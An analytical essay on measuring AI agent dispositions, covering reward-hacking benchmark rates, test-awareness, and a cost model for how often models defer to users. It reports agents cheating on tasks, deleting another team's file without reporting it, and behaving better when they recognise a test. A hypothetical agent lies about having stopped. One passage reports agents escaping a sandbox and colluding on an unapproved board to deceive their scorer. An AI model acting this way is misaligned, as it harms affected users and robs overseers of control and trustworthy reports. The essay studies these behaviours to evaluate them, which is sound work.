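Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, is not meant to be neutral. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and lower is better. This score measures a disposition on a continuous scale, but the benchmark's name already implies that the high end is bad.

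In a scenario from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent could be called very compliant, because it freed up the space, or independent, because it ignored a limit that the user would obviously have wanted, but "cheating" describes the problem better than either word.

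| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a wide interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so we can't be confident about small differences between models. But the difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

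An average over 25 scenarios can still hide a hazard. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first could be safe for a company that never gives it that kind of task, but useless to one that always does. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a company can check the scenarios that resemble its own tasks.

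The ranking also changes with the kind of disobedience. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, but they cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A single trustworthiness score would average out this difference.

An openly evaluative score still needs a clear definition. In its own tests, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Another AI model checks each run for cheating but can miss cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower limits. The institute's definition leaves less to judgement than Gray Swan's, which includes crossing a boundary the agent "should not cross", but it could miss a case like the deleted file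 if nobody had written a rule against deleting it.

Models might also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The result is tentative, because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used only one task. But if it holds up, Fable 5.2's 4.1% on the tracker may underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary work.

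Gray Swan says it funds the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### One score, two verdicts

When both ends of a trait are useful, the neutral approach works best if the user explicitly turns the score into a decision. Suppose a model gives way in 80% of 200 test disagreements, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. A company wants to use it to help people write wedding speeches, and a hospital wants to use it to check prescriptions.

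If the model gives way equally often whether the user is right or wrong, then

average cost of a disagreement = y × (1 − q) × a + (1 − y) × q × b,

where *y* is how often the model gives way and *q* is how often the user is right. The cost of giving way to a user who is wrong is *a*, and the cost of resisting a user who is right is *b*.

People are nearly always right about what they want in their own speech, and a mistake in either direction does about the same harm. Doctors are usually right to override a warning too, but a dropped warning can injure a patient, while an unnecessary one wastes a few seconds. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

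| | Wedding speeches | Prescription checks |
|---|---|---|
| How often the user is right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Cost of giving way wrongly | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of resisting wrongly | 1 | 1 |
| Highest acceptable average cost | 0.30 | 2 |
| Acceptable score | At least 0.72 | At most 0.06 |
| Average cost at a score of 0.80 | 0.23 | 16.2 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

The whole margin of error is on one side of each threshold, so both verdicts are clear. A firm model that gives way only 3% of the time would get the opposite verdicts, with average losses of about 0.92 for speeches and 1.4 for prescriptions. The MTI's letters wouldn't help, because neither threshold matches one of its cut-offs.

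However, the calculation assumes that the model gives way equally often whether the user is right or wrong. Suppose a third model gives way to 95% of users who are right and only 3% of those who are wrong. Its average loss would be about 0.05 for speeches and 0.64 for prescriptions, which makes it the best of the three at both jobs. Yet in the hospital it would give way in about 77% of disagreements, because the doctors are usually right, so a hospital that required a score below 0.06 would reject it.

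Psychologists who study yes-or-no judgements separate how well someone can tell two cases apart from how ready they are to say yes. The same distinction would help in describing a model's compliance, which looks neutral partly because it combines two rates that aren't. We would like a model to give way more often when the user is right and less often when the user is wrong. The job matters only when a model can't do both well and has to trade one off against the other.

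To measure the two rates, a tester needs questions with known answers and users who are right in some conversations and wrong in others. The MTI's pushback test uses matters of opinion, and the user always disagrees, so it can't measure either rate.

### When no job makes a score acceptable

For some dispositions, changing the costs in the formula doesn't help. Suppose that in 5% of cases where the people responsible for an agent tell it to stop, it says it has stopped but secretly carries on. If the order was a mistake, obeying it would usually mean only losing some work, and they could restart the agent. If the order was right, secretly disobeying it lets the problem continue without anyone knowing. Even an employer who wants a very independent agent has no use for one that lies about this, because they could no longer rely on its reports about anything else.

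We might want a stolen agent to refuse the thief's orders, but this obvious counterexample is weak. The agent could refuse openly, as Anthropic's conscientious objector would, and the thief isn't one of the people responsible for it. A researcher might also keep a deceptive model in an isolated laboratory, but studying a model is different from giving it a job.

There is a reported case of this kind of independence. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

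Similarly, at the compliant end, no ordinary product needs a model that helps members of the public make chemical weapons. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get such help succeeds 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. The lower rate is better for every buyer.

No test can confirm that an agent meets a threshold of zero. If an agent stops honestly in all of 100 test runs, its true rate of secret defiance could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would be good evidence only if the agent behaved the same way when it didn't think anyone was testing it.
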